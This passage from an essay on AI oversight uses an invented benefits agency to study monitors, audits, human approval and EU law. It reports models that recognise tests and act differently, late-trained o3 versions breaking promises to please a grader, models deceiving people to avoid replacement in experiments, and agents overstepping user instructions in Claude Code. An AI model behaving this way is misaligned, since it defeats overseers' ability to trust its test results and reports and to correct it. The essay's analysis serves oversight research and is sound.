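Feinstein regards hearings as a powerful tool, whereas Ban and Hill doubt that Congress can control the modern bureaucracy. Their findings are compatible because an agency can stop repeating a particular problem and still make as many errors overall.

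Suppose the invented benefits agency gets 500,000 of its 10 million decisions wrong, an error rate of 5%. The fault with landlords' letters accounts for 30,000 of these errors. A committee holds a hearing about the letters, and the agency permanently fixes the fault. On Feinstein's measure this is a complete success, but the error rate has fallen only to 4.7%. If a later software update then causes 50,000 errors of another kind, the rate rises to 5.2%, even though the agency did everything the committee asked.

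Legislative pressure may work best when it targets a specific, fixable fault. Improper payments have many causes, including fraud by applicants, poor access to records and badly designed procedures, and no single fix removes them all. An overseer who wants fewer errors overall therefore needs to know how much each cause contributes before deciding which to pursue.

The two findings are compatible, but they may not both be true. Each relies on comparing agencies that committees chose to question with agencies they left alone, and the researchers could not assign hearings at random in either case.

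### Getting agencies to report

Both studies also depend on errors being recorded. The Government Accountability Office found that only half of agencies fully complied with the rules on reporting improper payments in fiscal year 2021. *The Politics of Police Data* (Cook and Fortunato, 2022) investigated whether agencies report more fully to legislatures that have the resources to scrutinise them.

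The Federal Bureau of Investigation asks every police agency in the United States for crime data each year. Agencies can ignore the request without penalty, and nobody audits what they send. Cook and Fortunato tracked 19,095 state, county and city agencies from 1960 to 2017 and recorded whether each had sent any data. They measured the capacity of each state's legislature by its members' pay, the length of its sessions and its spending on staff. California's legislators earn $114,877 a year and have an average of 18 staff each, while New Hampshire's 424 legislators earn $100 a year and share 150 staff.

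Police agencies were more likely to report when their state legislature's capacity increased. Cook and Fortunato estimate that between 1,200 and 1,300 more agencies would report each year if every legislature's capacity rose from Texas's level, which is about average, to Michigan's. Term limits, which deprive a legislature of experienced members, were associated with less reporting. Cook and Fortunato argue that a legislature with a reputation for scrutiny makes agencies more forthcoming in general, even if legislators haven't asked for these particular data.

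An agency can reply to the request with incomplete data, so Cook and Fortunato compared the official numbers of killings by police with counts that newspapers and independent projects had compiled for 2013 to 2016. The official total was at least 50% lower every year. In 2015 Michigan's police reported almost all the known killings, while Florida's reported none.

States with stronger legislatures had fewer unreported killings. Cook and Fortunato estimate that raising every legislature's capacity to California's level would reduce unreported killings by between 284 and 670 a year. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on whether agencies reply. Legislatures' capacity hardly changed over the four years, so the comparison is between states, which may differ in other ways that affect reporting. Term limits, which were associated with less reporting in the longer study, made no difference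 here.

A change in the law allowed a better test. Since 2011, seven states have required people from outside an officer's agency to investigate deaths involving the officer. Once outsiders know about a death, an agency has less to gain from leaving it out of its figures and is more likely to be caught if it does. Cook and Fortunato compared changes in these states and elsewhere and found that the laws reduced the number of unreported killings by an average of 5 to 10 a year. The estimate concerns reporting, not police conduct. If a state's police start to report every killing, the official total will rise even if the number of killings stays the same.

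## Where an AI system resembles an agency and where it does not

Police agencies seem to report deaths more fully when they expect outsiders to notice a gap in the figures. Software has no reputation or career to protect, so oversight that relies on such expectations may have no effect on an AI system. Oversight that only needs somebody to notice an error and somebody else to fix it could work at least as well for an AI system as it does for agencies.

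Five premises underlie the case for fire alarms:

1. The principal cannot watch everything the agent does.
2. Other people see the agent's violations.
3. Those people can report what they see, and will.
4. The principal can act on the reports.
5. The agent changes its behaviour in response.

A principal who could watch everything would not need alarms. If any of the other premises is false, alarms will miss violations or fail to stop them.

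### Who sees what the system does

People can watch an even smaller share of an AI system's work than of an agency's. Kolt notes that the owner of a trained system can copy it without limit, and that a single platform can deal with billions of people. But software can read everything an AI system does, while no legislature has had an inspector who reads every file at an agency. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that it is now common for a language model to review an AI agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

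Such monitors help most with faults that someone has foreseen. If the benefits agency gave its monitor the same wrong rule about landlords' letters that the deciding system follows, the monitor would pass all the denials. Kolt adds that AI monitors can fail in the same ways as the systems they watch. Monitoring may also be getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties monitors depend on are weakening. Taylor and colleagues, who did the underlying research, found that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

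Reports from outside therefore remain valuable, and many of the people an AI system affects can supply them. A claimant who sent in a valid letter and got a refusal can see the mistake without knowing anything about AI. But other errors, such as benefits granted by mistake, have no victim who would notice.

Even a claimant who sees the mistake may not know that an AI system made it. A caseworker's mistake may be isolated, but a faulty system has probably made the same one for everyone in the same position. A claimant who blames a caseworker therefore has less reason to ask whether others have the same complaint. Asking the system whether it is an AI may not settle the matter. In June 2026, AISI released RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask.

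A caseworker who receives an improper instruction can warn a manager, a union or a journalist. An agency that replaces a thousand caseworkers with software also loses a thousand people who might give such a warning.

Whether people report what they see depends on the channels open to them. Congress required agencies to give notice and written reasons, and gave people the right to sue. An organisation that uses AI has to build its own equivalents unless the law already provides them. It may also have no one like Washington's lobbyists to take up other people's complaints. The 30,000 claimants with landlords' letters do not know one another, and each has seen only their own refusal.

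### One complaint, thousands of errors

An organisation can act on a report about software far more thoroughly than a legislature can on one about an agency. It can search the system's logs, and Kolt observes that researchers can run experiments on AI agents that would be impossible with people.

Suppose a claimant complains that the benefits system ignored a landlord's letter. A reviewer finds the letter in the file and reruns the claim, changing only the letter, which is replaced with a lease for the same rent. This time the system grants the claim, so the type of document made the difference. The agency then searches the log and finds 40,000 denials in the past year where the claimant had sent a letter but no lease. It reruns all of them with a lease substituted, and 30,000 become grants. Reviewers spend 100 hours reading 400 of these to confirm that the claimants qualified. By following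 up one complaint, the agency has found 30,000 probable errors, while a random check would have reached only a few hundred of them.

An investigator could not do this with caseworkers. A caseworker who decided the same claim twice would remember the first version or guess the purpose of the test, and the investigator would learn little about colleagues with other habits.

Rerunning a case with one fact changed at a time tests whether each fact mattered, and is also better evidence than the system's own account of its reasons. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that an AI agent typically produces its explanation after the decision. The explanation may mention a missing document when something else determined the outcome.

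A reviewer can test whether a fact affected a decision by changing that fact and running the system again. The agency must have kept the exact version of the system that made the decision and everything the system read at the time, because an AI agent that looked up outside records would find different records today. Language models usually involve some randomness, so the reviewer may need to run each version of a claim several times and compare how often each succeeds. The agency also has to suspect the right fact, since files contain hundreds of details that a reviewer could change.

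The uniformity that makes an AI system's errors easy to trace also means that each error affects more people. A caseworker who misunderstands the rule on letters might wrongly refuse a few hundred people before anyone notices. A model that makes the same error wrongly refuses every claimant the error affects, in every office, from the first day.

### Updates that change every decision

A government agency usually changes slowly, because new staff arrive a few at a time and existing staff keep old habits even when their instructions change. An AI system can change completely overnight when its developer releases a new version, which makes last month's audit out of date. Legislators have time to object to a new agency rule because of delays before it takes effect, but a new version of an AI system has no such delay unless the operator creates one.

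One way to create such a delay is to test the new version on old cases before it decides any real ones. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for chatbots. It took past conversations, deleted the old model's reply, had the new model write another, and counted undesirable behaviour such as lying about the use of tools. The study covered 20 kinds of bad behaviour and about 1.3 million conversations. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 it would be 15 or about 7. Some errors were much larger.

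The benefits agency could run a month of past claims, about 830,000, through both versions and have reviewers read only those decided differently. If 4,000 decisions changed, reading them would take 1,000 hours, about 3% of the year's review time. The fault with landlords' letters would cause about 2,500 of the changes, so reviewers would be very unlikely to miss it.

Replaying old cases can still miss rare faults. OpenAI could not expect to measure behaviour that occurred less than once in 200,000 messages, a rate that would mean 50 claims a year at the benefits agency. The method also assumes that future cases will resemble old ones. AI agents are harder to test this way because they search websites and alter files, and repeating those actions on live systems could do damage. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had enough background material,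 a program used to distinguish simulated runs from real ones did little better than chance.

### Whom a threat can influence

Rauba and colleagues use the example of a gold miner, retold here with simpler numbers, to show how a reward can change an agent's behavior. The employer cannot see whether the miner works hard. The miner finds either $500 or $2,000 of gold. Hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one in three to two in three, but costs the miner effort worth $100.

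A miner on a fixed wage gains nothing from working hard, so the employer can expect $1,000 of gold. A $300 bonus for the larger find is just enough to make hard work worthwhile. Hard work raises the miner's chance of earning the bonus from one-third to two-thirds, which adds $100 to the miner's expected pay and makes up for the effort. The employer then expects $1,500 of gold and pays an average bonus of $200, which leaves $1,300 before the fixed wage.

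The bonus works because the miner wants money and thinks ahead, and a deployed model may do neither. Kolt cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who argue that a penalty can deter a robot only if someone has written the penalty's cost into the robot's algorithm. Programming an AI agent to value its own money would be a strange remedy, since the agent's interests could then conflict with those of the person it works for. Many AI failures also come from a lack of competence, which threats would not fix.

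Deterrence can still work on the developer, who trains the model, and the operator, who deploys it. Kolt notes an argument that AI producers may be very sensitive to reputational damage. Developers can also respond to failures. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. It found that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

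This lengthens the route from a complaint to a correction. A claimant complains to the benefits agency, which may be able to change the system's instructions but not the model underneath. To get the model changed, the agency must persuade a developer with many other customers. The agency can credibly threaten to switch the system off only if it can manage without it, and an agency that has dismissed its caseworkers would struggle to. Kolt warns that shutting down AI agents in important roles may be too costly.

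Once the developer corrects a fault, however, the correction can apply to every decision at once. No staff need retraining, but the agency should still check that the correction has not caused a new fault elsewhere.

### When a model recognises a test

An audit is useful only if the behaviour it examines resembles behaviour in normal operation. People often act differently when they know they are being studied, and *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) raises the same concern about AI. A model that recognises a safety test might behave well only during the test, or deliberately do badly on it.

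Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it is now common. AISI found that before its release, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one test, according to a Chinese news report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). A model can consider this possibility without changing its behaviour. But Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not estimate the size or even the direction of the effect.

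AI systems can behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what a test was about. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test did, and a correct description moved the results in the opposite direction from a false one. An overseer therefore cannot assume that models behave better in tests and lower every score by the same amount.

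Realistic test material reduces test awareness. When OpenAI asked its GPT-5.2 model to classify conversations, the model labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but almost 100% of those from traditional test sets. A benefits agency can protect its audits even more simply by picking cases after the system has decided them, so that the system cannot tell which ones reviewers will read. Test awareness is a bigger obstacle to auditing models before deployment, which AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes from monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

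### When training teaches a model to please reviewers

A second problem can affect audits of real decisions too. A developer may want to improve the system by training the model on reviewers' verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a person or program grades the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model could learn to make better decisions or just to produce what the grader likes, and these look identical as long as the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants.

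Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They made two copies of each of several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of a training run. They trained one copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents that reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that ignored the grader would have no reason to break the promise more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing.

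| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader seemed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader much more closely. The grader's influence on coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, also tended to grow during training, though not equally on every test. The influence of other parties, such as users, changed little when no grader was involved, which suggests that training had not simply made the model more obedient to everyone.

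The experiment shows that training can strengthen a model's tendency to favour a grader over its users. Højmark and colleagues argue that a good score on a safety test then cannot distinguish a model with the right aim from one that aims to satisfy the grader. The experiment does not show how often models in public use favour a grader, because these versions of o3 had received no safety training and the researchers had deliberately given them false beliefs.

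Suppose the benefits agency's reviewers are a little more likely to approve a denial that comes with a long, confident explanation. Training the AI system on their verdicts would then favour such explanations, and the error rate found by the same reviewers would fall even if the decisions were no better. The agency could guard against this by keeping some audit results out of training and having other reviewers, with independent evidence, check the same cases. Officials who grant doubtful claims to avoid complaints pose a similar problem, so in this respect an AI system may resemble an agency more than one would expect, given that money does not motivate it.

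### What principal-agent theory predicts

Economists have studied principals and agents for decades, but writers on AI disagree about how much that work reveals about AI systems. One dispute began with a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems pursue whatever is easy to measure and people gradually lose control. Automated law enforcement, for example, would reduce complaints while giving the public a false sense of security.

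The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that research on agency does not support such fears. Agents can earn "agency rents", extra gains they get because the principal cannot see everything they know and do. Hanson expects the principal's losses from these rents to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so a principal who delegates twice as much loses about twice as much and still comes out ahead. Economic models typically assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so as clever as an agent could be, yet the losses in these models are modest. Hanson suggests that a twelve-year-old monarch would probably be better off with more capable advisers.

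Hanson's argument is a good reason to doubt that intelligence alone makes an agent harder to oversee, but it is less reassuring about AI systems in particular. Most of the economic models assume that the principal can enforce a contract, and they give little guidance on agents that can do things the principal has never thought of. Their conclusions also often change with their assumptions. Nor do they cover Christiano's scenario, in which AI systems could gain a little influence from each task and use it later, without a large loss on any single task. Hanson thinks that anyone who claims AI is radically different from other agents has to show why.

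Hanson also says that delegation is harder when agents' actions are hidden, when the agents are hard to replace with similar ones, and when they can coordinate. Some of these conditions fit AI systems well. An organisation that makes every decision with one model has no second agent to compare that model with. If it runs many copies of the model, they share the same faults without coordinating.

Researchers have more recently applied the theory to systems where one AI agent supervises others. Rauba and colleagues argue that these systems meet both conditions for a principal-agent problem. First, each subordinate agent reads material that its supervisor does not see, and its reasoning may stay hidden. Second, the agents' goals can diverge, as they have in experiments where models deceived people to avoid replacement. Most of the evidence for such conflicts comes from simulations, so it does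 not establish how often they arise in ordinary work. The information gap exists either way, and a person who reads only the supervisor's summary is one step further from the original decision.

Rauba and colleagues recommend mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that self-interested agents produce a good result. A mechanism assigns rewards and penalties, which work only on an agent that responds to them, and also restricts which outcomes are possible, which requires no assumption about the agent's motives. The benefits agency could, for instance, block any denial for missing evidence unless the system names the missing document and the rule that requires it. A claimant with a valid letter would then have something specific to dispute, much as Congress intended when it required agencies to give reasons.

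## Approving each decision and the problem of rubber-stamping

The most familiar safeguard for AI is to require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, which engineers call keeping a "human in the loop". This can stop a wrong decision before it harms anyone, which audits and complaints usually cannot do. But unlike a rule that blocks unexplained denials, it works only if the person is paying attention and would refuse a wrong decision.

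### What makes an approval a rubber stamp

Rubber-stamping means approving a decision without an examination that could have led to refusal. An approval can be a rubber stamp even if the decision was right, because the reviewer would have approved a wrong one without examining it properly. A reviewer who reads the whole file and misses a well-hidden error has made a mistake but has not rubber-stamped the decision.

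Even conscientious reviewers can rubber-stamp decisions if they don't see the right material. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), describe a biology laboratory that asked an AI agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group, and by chance the result fell within the accepted range. Anyone who checked only the final figures would have approved them.

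Passi and Singh argue that overseers need to know what a system can and cannot do, see what it is doing, control it, and be able to step in before a failure does damage. Developers tend to provide a pause button or an approval prompt but neglect the knowledge and visibility people need to decide when to use it.

A high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping, because most decisions may be right. If 5% of the benefits agency's decisions are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 95% of them, a reviewer who catches half the errors approves 97.5%, and a rubber-stamper approves them all. If the system improves until only 0.5% are wrong, the perfect reviewer approves 99.5%. For a reviewer who never refuses a correct decision:

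*share refused = error rate × catch rate*

An approval rate of 97% could mean that 3% of decisions are wrong and the reviewer stops all of them, or that 22% are wrong and the reviewer stops about one in seven of them.

An organisation can tell these possibilities apart by planting decisions it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer stops. If the reviewer stops 14 out of 100, the catch rate is about 14%, however many of the ordinary decisions are wrong. The organisation also has to count refusals of correct decisions, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch every planted error. The planted errors must resemble real ones, or the result will be a poor guide to how the reviewer handles ordinary work.

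### A dangerous command in every session

Anthropic measured such a catch rate for users of Claude Code, its AI agent for programming. Claude Code used to ask permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company has replaced most of these prompts with an AI model that checks proposed actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems.

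A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

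The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

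In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, since most of the commands are probably harmless, but users' settings are more revealing. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule broad enough to allow practically any command without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

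Yet users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. A plan describes the work ahead, so users can compare it with what they wanted. Some will reject a plan because they have changed their minds, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes. But it suggests that people who approve individual commands without reading them will still read plans and reject some.

The 13.6% figure may not hold for other reviewers. The testers were working on set tasks rather than their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command deleted files, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. The prompts also interrupted their coding, whereas a benefits reviewer's whole job is to review. These differences suggest that a professional reviewer would do better. But a professional could also do worse, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the planted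 commands were clearly dangerous, while many real errors look routine. Part of the decline after 50 prompts may have occurred because the testers who clicked fastest saw more prompts before the planted one.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These sessions involved real projects, which answers one objection to the experiment, but users chose their own settings and may have used manual approval for different kinds of work.

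### What a machine's first check leaves for people

The testers blocked only six, or about 5%, of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through. Requiring approval from both the check and the testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People can contribute more where the check is weak. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the AI agent had overstepped its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed software change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows what they meant, so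 asking them about consent is a better use of their attention than asking them to approve routine commands.

The check hands decisions back to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and outside testers have found attacks that get past the check.

A first check also changes the mix of cases that people see. If 5% of the benefits agency's 3 million denials, or 150,000, were wrong, a check with the earlier version's two error rates would flag 124,500 of them, along with 11,400 correct denials. Over 90% of the 135,900 flagged cases would be real errors, though the total is slightly more than the 128,000 that the reviewers can examine.

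Reviewers would then no longer be searching for rare errors, but they might start to accept the check's flags as automatically as they once accepted the denials. Another 25,500 wrong denials would go out without anyone seeing them.

### Why people approve what they should refuse

Careless approval has several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, can affect a reviewer from the first case. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which inexperienced readers of medical scans went from 79.7% correct ratings to 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Reviewers are also subject to anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own view. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI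 Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list one remedy, which is to have reviewers record their own decision first. In the benefits agency, reviewers would read the claim and record a decision before learning whether the system had granted it.

Approval fatigue sets in as requests accumulate and people stop paying close attention to them. This seems to have happened in Anthropic's study, where testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions but only 5% later. Breaks, rotation between tasks and fewer requests should help. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on, so rest alone would not have made them good reviewers.

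Rare errors create a separate difficulty, because reviewers who almost never find one learn to expect none. Passi and Singh say this can make a highly reliable AI agent harder to oversee than an unreliable one. Reviewers may also lose the skill to recognise errors. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice people get for when they have to take over.

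*The Institutional Window* includes a model of this loss. In it, people gain skill when they work on a case that the AI gets wrong, and lose skill over the cases they leave to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must work on a share *h* of all cases:

*h = γ / (φπ + γ)*

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the skill gained from working on a failure, and γ is the skill lost over a case left to the AI. If people gain as much skill from working on one failure as they lose over ten cases left to the AI, they have to work on 67% of cases to maintain their skill when the AI fails 5% of the time, and on 91% when it fails 1% of the time. These figures are too high if people also learn from cases that the AI gets right. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, which would help them maintain their skill.

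Even an alert, skilled reviewer can fail under time pressure. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that general-purpose AI delivers the promised savings only to the extent that people relax their checking. Passi and Singh describe a case in which researchers asked five cooperating AI agents which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages before answering with the names of two cities. A reviewer would need about half an hour to read those messages, which total 7,230 words.

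Finally, reviewers may have no reason to check decisions carefully. According to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people without suitable incentives to check an AI system's recommendations accept them by default, even when their own judgement would have been better. Bonuses that varied with the situation improved results, but they also made the work more demanding, and people completed fewer tasks.

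Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, just as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine gives users something to evaluate, whereas an AI agent asks them to authorise actions while its plan is still unfolding. They also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI weakens the critical thinking that oversight requires. This long-term effect is less well established than the decline within a single session, because some of the evidence for it comes from early studies and self-reports.

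### Why better AI makes attention more expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have shown that the incentive problem gets worse as AI improves. In their model, the reviewer is the agent and the employer is the principal, who cannot see how carefully the reviewer checks and so pays for results. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a more general version:

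1. The AI system gets a case wrong with probability *p*.
2. The reviewer chooses a level of effort *e*, which has a personal cost *c(e)*.
3. If the AI is wrong, the reviewer notices with probability *q(e)*, which rises with effort.
4. The final decision is therefore correct with probability *1 − p(1 − q(e))*.

Suppose the employer pays an amount *R* for every correct decision, and a reviewer who makes no effort notices nothing. Effort then adds *R × p × q(e)* to the reviewer's expected pay. The formula includes *p* because checking changes the result only when the AI was wrong. As *p* falls, the employer has to raise *R* in proportion to *1/p* to keep the reviewer working equally hard.

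In this invented example, a proper check takes $5 worth of the reviewer's effort and catches every error, and each uncaught error costs the employer $1,000.

| AI error rate | Value of a check to the employer | Cost of the reviewer's effort | Reward needed per correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 | $5 | $50 |
| 5% | $50 | $5 | $100 |
| 1% | $10 | $5 | $500 |

At an error rate of 1%, a check that takes $5 worth of effort brings a benefit of $10. But a reviewer who never looks will still collect the reward for a correct decision 99% of the time. Checking raises that chance by only one percentage point, so the employer would have to offer a reward of $500 to make up for the reviewer's $5 of effort, which is far more than the $10 benefit.

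The result depends on employers being unable to fine reviewers heavily. A $500 fine for each wrong decision would motivate a reviewer as much as a $500 reward for each correct one, but few people would take a job on those terms. The model also leaves out conscience and professional pride, both of which would reduce the reward needed. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, warns that professional norms alone are not enough when AI rarely fails.

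An employer in this position may limit its use of AI, let the AI work alone and accept some failures, or even choose a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. In their summary, Bastani and Cachon recommend another option, AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to check its work.

More elaborate pay schemes have the same problem. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on how accurate the reviewer's decisions are, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. This holds for random spot checks and for bonuses tied to overall accuracy, although the cost may rise more slowly than *1/p*.

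Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers to catch planted errors. If the employer in the example plants an error in 5% of cases and pays $100 for each one caught, checking adds $5 to the expected pay for every case, however accurate the AI is. The bonus costs the employer about $5 a case instead of $500. The scheme works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from real ones, so they suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes. It also assumes that reviewers miss errors because they choose not to try. A bonus does less for a reviewer with automation bias, who may be trying hard and still trust the machine too much. An organisation can still use planted errors to detect that problem and to measure the quality of its reviews routinely.

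### What European law requires of the reviewer

European law gives organisations reasons to involve a person in automated decisions, but neither of its two main rules sets the share of errors that person must catch.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

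Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can argue that it does not apply if a person takes part. This tempts organisations to have someone rubber-stamp the decisions, because that takes the least effort. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities require meaningful involvement by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

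EU governments are seeking changes to the GDPR. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) reported on 22 October that they had agreed on their position but still had to negotiate a final text, so Article 22 remained in force.

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly concerns the design of high-risk AI systems. Developers must build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

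- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the danger of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system.

Under Article 26, an organisation using such a system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires individual confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. Two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

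These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation of 8 July, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leave the wording of Article 14 unchanged, but they allow the European Commission to limit the article's application to some products if other EU safety law offers equivalent protection.

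Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to refuse, but it sets no minimum time per case and no maximum workload. Technical standards may eventually add such details. According to the updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by October 2026, and it covered quality management. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules list what overseers must do but hardly address whether they realistically can.

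Reviewers may be blamed for failures they could not have prevented. Passi and Singh call people in this position a "moral crumple zone", a term coined by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. If the benefits agency made its 20 reviewers approve all 10 million claims, every wrong denial could be traced to a named person who had about 11.5 seconds to notice the error. Passi and Singh want organisations to give overseers dedicated time and training, and to specify who may halt the system or contest its output.

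### Where individual approval is worth the cost

The best reason to keep individual approval is that it happens before the harm. If the benefits agency wrongly stops paying for someone's nursing care at home, an audit or a complaint may reveal the mistake, but only after the patient has gone without care. When a mistake would be grave and irreversible, even a review that might miss it can justify the reviewer's time.

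Such decisions are also likely to be a small part of the total, so reviewers can examine them properly. Suppose 2,000 of the agency's denials each year would end somebody's nursing care. Spending an hour on each, four times as long as usual, would take about 6% of the agency's review time. Each of the 20 reviewers would see about two such cases a week, too few to cause approval fatigue. They would have time to read the evidence before looking at the system's decision, and to phone the patient if a document was missing.

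*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar division, in which a person approves decisions above a set value or those that affect vulnerable people, and people monitor the rest less closely. The agency could also let the system continue someone's care by itself but allow only a person to end it, with care continuing until that person decides. The agency would then pay for some care that people were no longer entitled to, but fewer patients would lose care they needed.

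A second reviewer adds most when both reviewers are reasonably good. Two people who each catch 80% of errors would together catch 96%, provided they work independently and do not tend to miss the same ones. Under the same conditions, two who each catch 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, would together catch only about 25%.

The agency should not let the system decide which cases are serious enough for human review, because a serious case that it mislabels would never reach a reviewer. A fixed rule that sends every denial of nursing care to a reviewer is cruder but easier to check. The agency can plant errors among these cases to test whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers miss most of the errors even with an hour for each case, their approval offers patients little protection, and the agency would do better to stop using the system for these decisions.

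## Sampling audits

Even if reviewers approve every denial of nursing care, almost all of the benefits agency's 10 million decisions still take effect without anyone reading them. A sampling audit lets the agency estimate how many of these decisions are wrong, which it cannot do by counting complaints. The audit does not directly help most people who receive a wrong decision, because their cases are not in the sample.

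### What a random sample can establish

In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection, so wrong decisions tend to turn up in the sample about as often as they occur overall. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 randomly chosen claims and find that the system got 50 of them wrong. The agency's best estimate is then that 5% of all its decisions are wrong. Another 1,000 claims would have given a slightly different answer, and the usual formula for this uncertainty is:

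*margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)*

Here *p* is the share of wrong decisions in the sample and *n* is the number of cases examined. The margin is about 1.35 percentage points, which puts the error rate between 3.65% and 6.35%, or 365,000 to 635,000 wrong decisions a year. The figure 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that if the agency repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the ranges it calculated would contain the true rate.

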